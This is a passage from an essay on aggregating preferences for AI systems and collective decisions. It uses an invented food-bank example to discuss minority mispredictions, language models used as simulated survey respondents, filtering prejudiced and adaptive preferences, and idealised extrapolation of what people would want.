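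The proposed remedy is to train one model on everyone, then make a copy for each minority and train it further on that group's choices. A final model learns to reproduce the original model's predictions for majority users and the specialised copies' predictions for minority users. The method needs group labels only during training. Accuracy rose to 74% for minority users and stayed at 79% for majority users. Giving minority data more weight achieved 73% and 76%, so most of the improvement for minority users doesn't require the more complex method.

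Real raters show a smaller gap. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tested a standard classifier on ratings of how toxic online comments were, from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.87 points for White annotators, 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, though the test included fewer than half as many Asian annotators as Black ones. A group's small size therefore isn't enough to cause large errors, and its judgements also have to differ from the majority's.

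In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) makes the stronger claim that models systematically mispredict minority annotators even when they capture the majority well. One of the two works cited for this, *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023), provides mixed evidence. When annotators belonged to the group that a comment targeted, a model that saw only the text missed their individual ratings by 0.89 points, almost the same as the 0.88 for all annotators. Its error was larger for the targeted group's average rating, at 0.76 compared with 0.49. But each comment had only five raters, so a targeted group's average may come from one or two people, which makes it harder to predict regardless of the group's views.

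### Modelling each annotator

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning so that developers would have to choose whose judgement a classifier follows. Their software predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. It uses the comment's text, a learned code for each group the annotator belongs to, and a learned code for the annotator. The group codes allow the software to use ratings from other members of those groups, and the individual code captures how the annotator differs from their groups.

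A moderator then describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four ethnic groups. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, which shows the moderator how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

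Modelling individuals reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.61. The error was 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.60 for White annotators. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities reduced the average error only to 0.81, so about two-thirds of the gain came from learning about particular people. When 18 content moderators designed juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset implied, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. Whether those changes were improvements depends on whether the moderators chose the right jurors.

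Fleisig and colleagues built a system that doesn't need a moderator to choose the group. It predicts which group a comment targets and then how annotators from that group would rate it. Adding descriptions of annotators' demographics and online experiences cut its error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. But the system identified exactly the right groups for only 58% of the comments the researchers checked.

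Both systems made predictions about annotators from pools that had already supplied many ratings. Predicting the ratings of new annotators is harder, as Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a Llama 3 model on five datasets with 2,614 annotators in all. When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, knowing their age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, and knowing their ID number improved them much more. When the test annotators were new, neither kind of information noticeably improved predictions over using the text alone.

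Most of the benefit from demographics came from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, for whom the description worked like an ID number. This may also have helped Fleisig and colleagues' system, since more than 90% of the profiles in their data each matched only one annotator.

A food bank could therefore learn a lot about one resident from 40 of their answers, but perhaps very little about a neighbour from the neighbour's age and ethnicity. In the invented city, though, ethnicity is informative because the groups differ by 35 points. The managers can find out how informative it is in their own data by leaving some respondents out when they fit the model and then predicting those respondents' answers.

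### Language models as simulated respondents

Even without any local replies to learn from, a language model can produce answers for people nobody surveyed. Researchers can ask it to answer the survey as a member of a group, or to estimate what percentage of the group would give each answer. Some successful replications of human studies have encouraged the practice. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) instead examines individual, free-text answers to questions on which groups differ.

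The researchers recruited 3,200 Americans across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then had four models from 2023 play each identity 100 times per question, and used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or those of the people imitating them.

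When models playing a White person were asked what it is like to be White, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues think this happens because the writer's identity is seldom recorded in online text, so a large part of what a model learns about a named group comes from outsiders. They found no such effect when models judged whether a comment was toxic.

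The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. When asked a question 100 times, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer categories. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. Prompting with names worked somewhat better than using identity labels. For example, "Darnell Pierre" instead of "Black man" often brought answers closer to what Black participants wrote.

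Flattening and shrinkage can push a prediction in opposite directions. In the food bank minority, 20% support shortest trips. A language model that always gave the minority's most common answer would produce an estimate of 0%, whereas the pooled estimate was 47%.

### Two tests from 2026

Newer models can estimate a group's average rating well. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 members of the group in question had rated each comment. A single answer from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, the model's answer was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

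That is useful when the alternative is three to five ratings, but so few ratings give only a rough estimate. If a comment divides women evenly, the average of four women's yes-or-no answers has a standard error of 25 points, compared with 7 points for 50 answers. So even the food bank's 50 minority replies should be more informative than a model this accurate, if the people who replied are typical of the minority.

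In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, Amin and colleagues found that a model's errors grew as groups became more specific and were larger for Black raters than for White ones. They also found that people were better than most models at judging which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, apparently because the model began to apply its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting the group's opinion.

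Role-playing produced much worse results in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026). The study had 23 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, rate 7,210 texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five possible ratings with the ratings from real members of each group. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant the two were at opposite ends of the scale.

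Without a demographic profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. For models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, adding a profile made little difference on average, but it improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. For offensiveness ratings, telling a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from their real ratings. The loss was 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. Larger models gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did.

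The profiles seem to have triggered stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator, but a Black profile raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Models without instruction training improved for every group when given a profile, which suggests that this training causes the problem. Each text had only about six human ratings in total, so the figures for any one text are rough. The pattern held when Occhipinti and colleagues checked it with a different measure.

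These results are compatible because the studies used different tasks. Amin and colleagues asked models, mostly stronger ones, for one number about a group and compared it with very small human samples. Occhipinti and colleagues asked models to impersonate group members and reproduce the full spread of their answers. Anyone simulating a group should therefore ask the model to estimate the group's answer instead of impersonating its members. Both studies still found that models did worse for Black annotators, and neither tested opinions about how to distribute something scarce.

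### Real data needed before relying on a simulation

Before using simulated minority residents, the food bank's managers would need answers from real ones to the same kind of question. If 20% of minority residents favoured shortest trips, fifty answers would be enough to show that a prediction of 47% was wrong, but not a prediction of 28%. To measure minority support to within 5 points, the managers would need about 250 people chosen at random. If they used the same email volunteers as before, and 40% of those volunteers favoured shortest trips, a simulation that predicted 40% would pass the check even if the true figure were 20%.

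With 250 real answers to a question, nobody needs a simulation of that question. The method saves work only when there are many questions and real answers to some of them show how far to trust the rest. If the managers had 60 questions, they could pick 10 at random and put them to 250 people from each group. They should then check three things:

- **The gap between the groups.** A model can get the citywide figure right while exaggerating or erasing the difference.
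- **The spread of answers within the minority**, including among smaller groups such as older minority women, for whom the managers would have to recruit extra people.
- **Whether the simulation beats cheaper methods**, such as the same model without a demographic profile, or a pooled estimate from the replies already in hand.

If the simulation fails the check for the minority, good average accuracy across the city doesn't justify keeping it. If it passes, the managers would still have to repeat the check whenever they changed the model or the prompt's wording, since either can change the estimates considerably. Even then, the simulated residents' answers could provide evidence, in Coyne's sense, but not authority.

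## Handling prejudiced and adapted preferences

Suppose every resident has answered every question honestly, so the food bank's managers no longer have to predict what anyone wants. Some residents still want the minority districts to get less food because they dislike the people there, and an accurate preference model will include that wish. Others ask for very little because they have had so few deliveries for so long, and managers who follow the model will send them very little. Better data won't solve either problem, so the managers have to decide whether to act on what people say they want.

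### Preferences about what other people get

The best-known argument for ignoring a hostile wish comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) sets out his reasoning and partly rebuilds it. Dworkin separates personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant may want a law school to exclude Black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference. He may also want it out of contempt for Black people, which is an external preference.

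Dworkin criticizes utilitarianism, here the view that the best policy is the one that satisfies people's preferences most in total. He thinks it appeals to people because it gives everyone's preferences equal weight. But if external preferences count, your chance of getting something depends on how much other people like or respect you, as well as on how many want the same thing. Choosing policies by the total then no longer treats people as equals, even though everyone's preferences are included.

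An invented vote shows the effect. The food bank can afford one new depot, either in a minority district or in the city centre, and asks ten residents where they want it. Positive points measure how much a resident wants it in the minority district, and negative points measure how much they want it in the centre.

| Residents | Personal points each | External points each | Vote on own stake | Vote on everything |
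|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minority residents | +5 | 0 | Minority district | Minority district |
| 2 majority residents who live nearby | +1 | 0 | Minority district | Minority district |
| 1 majority resident who lives nearby and dislikes the minority | +1 | −3 | Minority district | Centre |
| 3 majority residents who live near the centre | −2 | 0 | Centre | Centre |
| 2 majority residents who never use the food bank and dislike the minority | 0 | −3 | None | Centre |

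If only personal preferences count, the minority district wins five votes to three, or by 7 points. If external preferences count too, it loses six votes to four, or by 2 points. Two of the three votes that change the result come from people who will never visit either depot, and the third comes from someone who would have used the depot he voted against.

Some utilitarians reply that hostility is rarely strong enough to matter. R. M. Hare grants that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it outweighed all the suffering involved, but says that no real Nazi had a desire that intense. Chang answers that the desire needn't be intense, because enough mild bigots can outweigh any small group of victims. He therefore thinks a theory has to exclude such preferences entirely rather than discount them. If the food bank gave external points half weight, the minority district would win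 the depot by 2.5 points, but with five hostile residents instead of three, it would lose even at half weight.

### Laundering

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He first replaces people's preferences with those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. He doesn't rely on this to remove ill will, so he separately excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". In his view, we have reason to satisfy other people's wishes because we have goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, and all their other wishes still count.

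In *Laundering preferences*, the political theorist Goodin (2010) starts from the same problem, that theories counting only satisfaction can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. He proposes an input filter, which removes certain preferences before anyone adds them up. An output filter, such as a constitutional right, counts every preference but forbids certain results. Goodin prefers to filter inputs because a government that weighs its citizens' contempt for a group has already insulted that group, even if a right later blocks the policy.

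Goodin also tries to justify laundering preferences by appealing to what people themselves want. Some people wish they were free of a prejudice, and ignoring it respects that wish. Others may agree to stop interfering in their neighbours' lives if the neighbours do the same. Neither reason covers a committed bigot who is proud of the prejudice and expects nothing in return. For that case Goodin uses an argument close to Harsanyi's, that the reasons for counting preferences at all are also reasons for leaving some out.

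### Objections to the filter

Filtering out external preferences also removes kind ones. In the food bank's original vote, greatest need beat shortest trips by 52 to 48, and 36 of the 52 votes came from the majority. Suppose every majority resident would benefit more from shortest trips, and every minority resident from greatest need. A vote based only on personal stakes would then favor shortest trips by 80 to 20, because the filter would remove the majority's generosity, which the minority needed to win.

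Harsanyi's filter would keep those 36 votes, since it removes only ill will. But it would also keep kindness that favors one group, which can do the same damage. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when Black people do well but more pleased when other white people do. If most people in a city feel this way, the smaller group loses out although nobody wishes it harm. Harsanyi later came to support excluding all external preferences.

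A better approach is to keep the broad filter and measure how much each person has at stake. If the greatest-need policy takes 1 point from each majority resident and gives 5 to each minority resident, the total gain is 100 and the total loss is 80, so the policy wins without relying on anyone's generosity. This requires comparing one person's gain with another's, which many economists refuse to do. Harsanyi thinks the refusal is inconsistent, because such comparisons assume that other people resemble us, and that same assumption is our only ground for believing they have feelings. The assumption seems reasonable for hunger, but weaker for most of what people ask of a chatbot.

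Another objection is that the filter treats people unequally. Dworkin called counting external preferences "double counting", but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out is undercounting, since people with strong views about others lose part of their say. Chang agrees that calling it "double counting" assumes what needs to be proved. Dworkin also argues that utilitarians must regard Nazism as false and so can't consistently help to advance it. This argument is too broad, because it would equally exclude preferences based on any rival theory of justice, including egalitarian ones. It is also not strictly a contradiction to think a view false and still count the wishes of those who hold it.

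Chang instead justifies the filter by appealing to equal concern. If we count preferences because everyone matters equally, we have no reason to count a preference that some people should matter less. That seems right to me only if we accept the premise, which a person who counts preferences merely to keep the peace could reject.

The filter should still not remove preferences that rest on people's moral views about their own lives. Dworkin would discount even personal preferences that depend on moral or political beliefs. Chang points out that a planner who did this would see no benefit in the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and might try to make them recycle less. A food-bank client's refusal to eat pork on religious grounds is a personal preference that should count in full, unlike a wish that nobody else receive pork.

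It is harder to tell from behaviour whether a preference is personal or external. The law-school applicant's vote looks the same whichever reason he has, and so does a resident's choice between two delivery sites. A person's own explanation may not settle the question either. Someone who says he finds the minority's presence unpleasant is reporting his own discomfort, and if freedom from discomfort is one of his goods, every external preference becomes personal. Chang suggests that Dworkin must mean something narrower by a "good", perhaps only sensory or physical experience. Under that definition, an extra ten minutes of walking would affect a resident's goods, but distaste for the neighbours would not.

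Dworkin proposes creating rights against the decisions that external preferences are most likely to have produced, instead of trying to separate the motives. A survey designer has more options than a legislature because the designer can ask respondents directly about their stakes.

Finally, any filter brings in the values of whoever builds it. Excluding antisocial wishes requires a definition of "antisocial", as Baum noted about excluding antisocial people. Harsanyi notes that an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, wanted to count only legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for them. Harsanyi says a satisfactory theory of such interests would be a major step forward, but he leaves the problem for another occasion. But counting every preference is also a value judgement. Chang likens a planner who does so in part to a pollster, since the planner's policies depend on how popular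 each prejudice is. Designers have to decide what to count, but they can use a short, public rule that the people it restricts can challenge.

### When deprived people ask for less

Filtering out hostile preferences doesn't help people who have stopped wanting what they lack. Suppose a food bank serves two districts, West and East, with equal numbers of equally hungry households. West has usually received 40 loads a month and East 20, and each now asks for its usual amount. If the food bank has 60 loads and follows the requests, it sends 40 and 20 again, and everyone is satisfied. Sending 30 to each would be fairer, but a satisfaction survey would count it as a failure, because West would get ten fewer loads than it asked for and East would get ten it never requested.

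The social theorist Jon Elster calls such wishes adaptive preferences. His essay in Sen and Williams's collection is named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. If only the fox's preferences count, keeping the grapes from it does it no harm. Elster thinks this is plainly wrong, since the fox dislikes the grapes because it can't have them. In their introduction, Sen and Williams add that people under a harsh regime may lack the courage even to desire freedom.

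Wanting little isn't always a symptom of adaptation. People learn from experience, and some deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do. Elster offers two rough tests:

- If a change in someone's wishes came from learning, it should survive a return to the old circumstances. If it came from habit, it will probably reverse.
- Losing an option may make people stop caring about differences between the things they can no longer have, but it shouldn't turn a firm ranking upside down. A household that preferred fresh vegetables to tins, and prefers tins once the vegetables stop coming, fails this test.

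Neither test is conclusive, and the first would require the food bank to raise East's deliveries and then cut them again, which would be cruel. Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous preference and can only list ways preferences fail to be autonomous.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes cases from India in *Women and Human Development*. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay and didn't protest, because she saw no prospect of change. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband and thought of abuse as part of a woman's lot. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme changed their minds, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. When asked what had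 changed most, they said that they were cleaner.

Their discontent rose as their lives improved. Elster describes a similar finding about American soldiers, who were more frustrated with the promotion system in the services where promotion was more common. He argues that becoming more independent can be worth being less satisfied, though he accepts that some of the frustration may come from inflated hopes. In either case, satisfaction scores don't reliably show whether East is getting enough.

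### The risk of paternalism

If the managers send East 30 loads because they judge its residents' wishes to be distorted, they are claiming to know the residents' interests better than the residents do. Begon describes the worry that to dismiss such preferences is to question the rationality of people whom society already excludes. She replies that critics conflate two uses of the term "adaptive preference". East's request can be a bad guide to what the food bank owes East and still be sensible for its residents to make, given what they have seen.

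Nussbaum looks for a position between two extremes. One gives all existing preferences equal standing, so that Vasanti's tolerance of abuse settles the matter. The other works out what is good for people without regard to what they want. Her list of basic entitlements sets out what people should be able to do, but leaves them free not to do it. For the food bank, this means making 30 loads available to East and letting residents turn some down. This works well for food, but less well for a decision that binds everyone, such as where to put a depot.

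Other theories keep preferences as the standard but count only well-informed or well-formed ones. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* argues that this stricter requirement encourages policies that override what people actually want. Economist Amartya Sen and legal scholar Cass Sunstein turn instead to democratic discussion, in which people can change their own minds.

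The philosopher Serene Khader's Deliberative Perfectionist Approach uses a broad idea of human flourishing to identify suspect preferences, then has aid workers talk to the people concerned before changing anything. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports her general approach but argues for separating the different states labeled "adaptive preferences", because they have different implications for aid work. East's residents may ask for 20 loads because they believe no more exist, because they have stopped wanting more, or because they are afraid to ask. The managers could correct the belief with a leaflet and address the fear with an anonymous survey, but reviving the desire may take months of better deliveries.

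### Rights and norms above preferences

All these remedies treat preferences as the target and try to correct them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are better used as evidence about something else. They distinguish elicited preferences, which a survey or rating task collects, from welfare preferences, which concern a person's own life, and from all-things-considered preferences, which also account for law and morality. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers may reflect the users' immediate welfare, but it ignores the people who own the stories. The designers could give copyright holders a veto.

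Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument about harm shows a limit of laundering. Suppose eight of ten annotators fail to notice an antisemitic trope in a chatbot's answer and mark it harmless. The eight may have no malice and no view about what Jews should get, in which case neither Dworkin's filter nor Harsanyi's removes anything. They conclude that a system trained on such labels will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing the annotators whom the harm would affect most or, where disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. The second rule gives a single careless or dishonest annotator a lot of power, so it suits cases in which a mistaken refusal does little harm.

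More generally, they want AI systems to follow norms suited to their role. A good assistant helps its user but refuses to harm others, whatever the user prefers. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this, since developers ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they personally want it. The people affected would negotiate the norms for each kind of system. Agreeing on a few requirements should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's wishes, and people can argue about written norms, unlike fitted weights.

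But negotiators bring their prejudices with them, and people who have learned to expect little may settle for little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject, which would stop the hostile residents from blocking a depot just because they dislike it. This test of reasonableness serves the same purpose as Dworkin's filter, and someone still has to apply it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow for norms that people would hypothetically agree on, which avoids a stalemate but gives the designers more room to guess in their own favour.

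Rights can protect people without anyone interpreting motives. The food bank might guarantee West and East 25 loads each and divide the other 10 by request, so that West gets 35 and East 25. Prejudice and habit can still influence how those 10 loads are divided, but not the first 50. Chang argues that people should be able to waive their rights when they would rather have something else, so East could exchange five loads for a freezer. But if East's residents have adapted to having little, they may also accept too little in exchange.

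### What a builder can do

The usual question, "Where should the food bank put the new depot?", draws answers that mix personal stakes, judgements of fairness and dislike. The managers should first ask residents about their own lives, such as which depot they would use and how much travelling it would save. Five points from a frightened or modest person may mean more than five from a confident one, so it helps to collect facts about meals and journeys as well as ratings.

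They can then ask for a judgement separately. One way, based on Harsanyi's idea of an impartial chooser, is to ask residents where they would want the depot if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the city. In the vote of ten, the minority-district depot is worth 0.7 points to the average person, so even a selfish resident should choose it. A prejudiced resident may still underestimate how much the minority would gain, and telling everyone the travel times and hunger figures would reduce that error.

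The setting affects the answers too. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the community's interests came to matter more to them during the meeting. Discussion may therefore help launder preferences. It can also produce conformity. Elster notes that a minority may go along with the majority just to escape the discomfort of disagreeing. The managers could hold the discussion in public and collect the answers in private.

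They should decide on the filter and the guaranteed loads before they see any totals. Otherwise, they could pick the version that gives the result they want. Afterwards they should publish both counts, five to three on personal stakes and four to six on everything, so that residents can see that the filter changed the outcome and can object to it.

Chatbot annotators need the same separation. A developer can ask them in one question whether an answer breaks a written rule, giving examples of slurs and tropes that people often miss, and in another whether the answer would hurt them personally.

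To check for adapted wishes, the managers can compare each district's requests with the number of meals its households skip. If a district requests little food but its households skip many meals, the managers can tell residents what other districts receive, send a larger amount for a few months, and then ask again. If East still returns the extra loads and its households no longer skip meals, the managers can accept its answer and send the food elsewhere.

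## Inferring what people would want if better informed

Filtering out hostile wishes requires a rule that somebody has to write and defend. One hope behind idealising extrapolation is that prejudice would fade if people knew more, so designers would not need such a rule. Some residents in the food-bank example subtracted 0.75 points from every site in a minority district. If they did so because they wrongly believed that food sent there goes to waste, a model of what they would want if they knew the facts should drop the penalty. But the facts may make no difference if they did so because they dislike the people who live there.

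### How better information could remove prejudice

Philosophers developed versions of this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed judging acts by whether an ideal observer would approve of them. This observer knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines everyone's experiences, and is impartial, calm and consistent. The observer is free of prejudice because Firth defines it as impartial, and knowledge alone might not have made it so.

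Later theories start from the actual person. In 1979 Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He expected many desires that people had copied from others or generalised from untypical examples to fail this test, and a lot of prejudice seems to arise in those ways. Peter Railton's 1986 theory is based on what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who craves milk but whose better-informed self would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

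Arbital's entry on CEV describes idealising a person by giving them more facts, more arguments or more self-knowledge. Self-knowledge can remove prejudice that someone has hidden from themselves. In Arbital's example, a man campaigns to ban green shoes and believes he does so out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change his mind.

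In a more serious case from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of what Fred really wants.

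A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes a simple way to do the factual part of this inference. The AI builds a model of how a person decides, separates the person's basic values from their beliefs about the world, replaces the beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. In the second run, someone about to drink bleach, thinking it is water, would put the glass down.

In the food bank example, this method corrects the prejudice only to the extent that it depends on belief. Suppose 0.5 of the 0.75-point penalty comes from the false belief about waste and 0.25 comes from dislike. Correcting the belief leaves a penalty of 0.25. The staff can't infer this split from the residents' choices between sites, so they would have to ask how residents would choose if they knew that no food was wasted in either district.

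### Prejudice that survives reflection

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought moral judgements must apply equally to everyone, and he accepted that a consistent fanatic could meet this requirement. His example is a Nazi who would agree to his own death if he discovered that he was Jewish. Allan Gibbard later imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and makes no mistakes in his reasoning. Neither man has a false belief or a contradiction that an AI could correct.

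Such people are probably very rare, so the examples show only that idealising can't guarantee a decent result. A milder case is more worrying because it is ordinary. Someone may know everything about how a neighbouring group lives and still care more about their own group. That person hasn't obviously made a factual mistake either.

Fred's case turns out well because he already disapproves of hatred. Yudkowsky's procedure also includes checking whether Fred wants a particular desire to count, before working out what follows from his desires. Neither this check nor Goodin's argument that laundering respects people's own wishes does much about someone who is proud of a prejudice.

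Reflection can also lead people to worse views. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through reasoning that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Few people would start out wanting that. Benatar could reply that he has thought further than most people, and settling the dispute would require a standard other than reflection. Baum accepts that we may not yet know whether such cases are exceptional.

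Hearing more arguments may even strengthen a prejudice by giving people better excuses for it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, note that people often begin with a conclusion and invent reasons for it. Outsiders who can't assess the argument will find it hard to tell such a rationalization from an honest discovery. An AI that reads minds might detect the deception, as it did with Fred, but a model fitted to survey answers has no access to the motive.

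### Which ideal self?

Even if reflection usually helps, a person may have more than one possible ideal self. David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed adviser would need to know what each possible life is like, and that some of this knowledge can't be combined. Someone who remembers city life can't also know what village life is like for a person who has never known anything else. An adviser's views might also change with experience, so it is unclear at what stage to take the advice.

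Sobel also worried that an adviser with far greater abilities might see an ordinary life much as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. That could be especially dangerous for people with cognitive disabilities, whose lives many people already undervalue. Railton asks what the adviser would want for the actual person, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the adviser still judges that person's life from a very different position. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that learning so much would change someone's character and so weaken their authority to speak for the person they used to be.

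Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealising produces too many selves to give one clear answer, which is a problem even for people who think value depends on our own attitudes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises similar doubts in *On the limits of idealized values*, although the idealising theory had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value. Different procedures can give different answers, and we have to choose between them using the same values we hoped to improve. He thinks there may be no single ideal self to discover, so we partly have to create our future selves.

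The order in which someone hears arguments can matter. In an invented example, a resident rates her preference between the food bank's two rules from 0 (shortest trips) to 10 (greatest need). She starts at 5 and dismisses any argument against the side she already favours. An argument about wasted fuel would move her down 2 points, and one about hungry children would move her up 2. She therefore ends at 3 if she hears the fuel argument first, and at 7 if she hears the one about children first.

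She hears the same two arguments in both cases, but their order changes her conclusion. If she hears about fuel first, she moves to 3, dismisses the argument about children, and ends up favouring shortest trips. If she hears about the children first, she ends at 7 and favours greatest need.

Her starting point also affects where she ends. A neighbour who starts at 4 ends at 2 in either order, and one who starts at 6 ends at 8. Reflection widens the gap between them from 2 points to 6. If the starting points come from prejudice, idealising these people increases the effect of that prejudice.

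Real people aren't usually this stubborn, but more realistic models have a similar problem. Some researchers simulate reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* guarantees that every simulated person reaches an equilibrium, but finds it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on just a few equilibria. Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) also finds no unique result, though the process increases agreement in his model. Both results depend on how the researchers represented reasoning, so neither shows how far human views would converge.

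Yudkowsky partly anticipates these problems. His AI would leave a matter open when idealised wishes diverge, and it would be more cautious when there is more "distance", his term for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Distance weakens an instruction to act more than it weakens a warning. For example, if our distant descendants would love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't make us eat it, but it might stop us from destroying all the cheesecake.

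This caution limits the damage from a bad extrapolation, but it isn't neutral between groups. If the food bank's AI can't tell which rule the resident would choose and leaves the matter open, current deliveries will probably continue, so a district that has received too little for years will keep receiving too little.

Designers also have to decide whether people reflect together or alone. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people growing and talking together, partly because he expects social forces to make them nicer. Baum points out that groups can also encourage conformity and favouritism towards their own members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Designers must also choose how long the reflection lasts and what to do about any contradictions that remain.

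Developers might be tempted to try several procedures for inferring what people would want if better informed, and keep the one whose result they like best. Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries at defining coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because the definition that finally passes may just be the first whose flaws nobody can see.

### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

Political scientists have a more modest method that needs no superintelligence. They estimate "enlightened preferences", the opinions people would express if they knew as much as the best-informed people with otherwise similar backgrounds. The method has four steps:

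1. Measure each respondent's knowledge, for example with a factual quiz.
2. Fit a model that predicts opinion from knowledge, group membership and other characteristics. Let the effect of knowledge differ between groups.
3. Set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leave their other characteristics unchanged, and predict their opinions again.
4. Average the new predictions, with each group weighted by its share of the population.

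Larry Bartels used this approach in *Uninformed Votes* (1996) to study American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, the simulated informed voters' probability of choosing a candidate differed from the actual voters' by about 10 percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out, so the overall result differed by about 3 points on average. Incumbents did almost 5 points better with the actual voters than with the simulated ones.

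Scott Althaus applied the method to policy questions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). His simulated informed public was generally more liberal on social questions but less keen on expanding the federal government. He also stressed that political knowledge is unevenly distributed, so ordinary polls may represent some groups' interests better than others'. Enlightened preferences are meant to correct this, but the same unevenness makes them hard to estimate for the groups that most need the correction.

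Suppose the food bank gives its 1,000 respondents a quiz about delivery costs and hunger. Only 5 of the 50 minority respondents do well.

| | Replies | Well informed | Support for shortest trips, all replies | Support among the well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 380 | 55% | 40% |
| Minority | 50 | 5 | 20% | 40% (2 of 5 people) |

We can learn almost nothing from the survey about what an informed minority would want, because the minority figure comes from five people. If one of them had answered differently, it would have been 20% or 60%, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 5% to 85%. So although a 35-point disagreement vanishes once everyone is well informed, the result is less encouraging than it looks.

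A statistical model can hide how little evidence there is. A typical formula is:

log-odds of favouring shortest trips = a + b × minority + c × informed + d × (minority × informed)

Here "minority" and "informed" are 1 if the description fits the respondent and 0 if it doesn't. The last term lets knowledge affect the two groups differently. With it, the model reproduces the 40% in the table. Many analysts would drop this term because five respondents are too few to estimate it well, but knowledge must then change the odds by the same factor in both groups. That factor is estimated almost entirely from majority respondents, and the estimate of informed minority support falls to about 9%. Including or dropping this term therefore determines whether the minority is estimated to move toward the majority's view or further away from it when informed.

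A larger sample would help, but it might have to be very large. To estimate informed minority support to within 10 points, the staff would need about 92 well-informed minority respondents. If only one in ten minority respondents does well on the quiz, the staff would need about 920 minority replies, which would also have to be representative.

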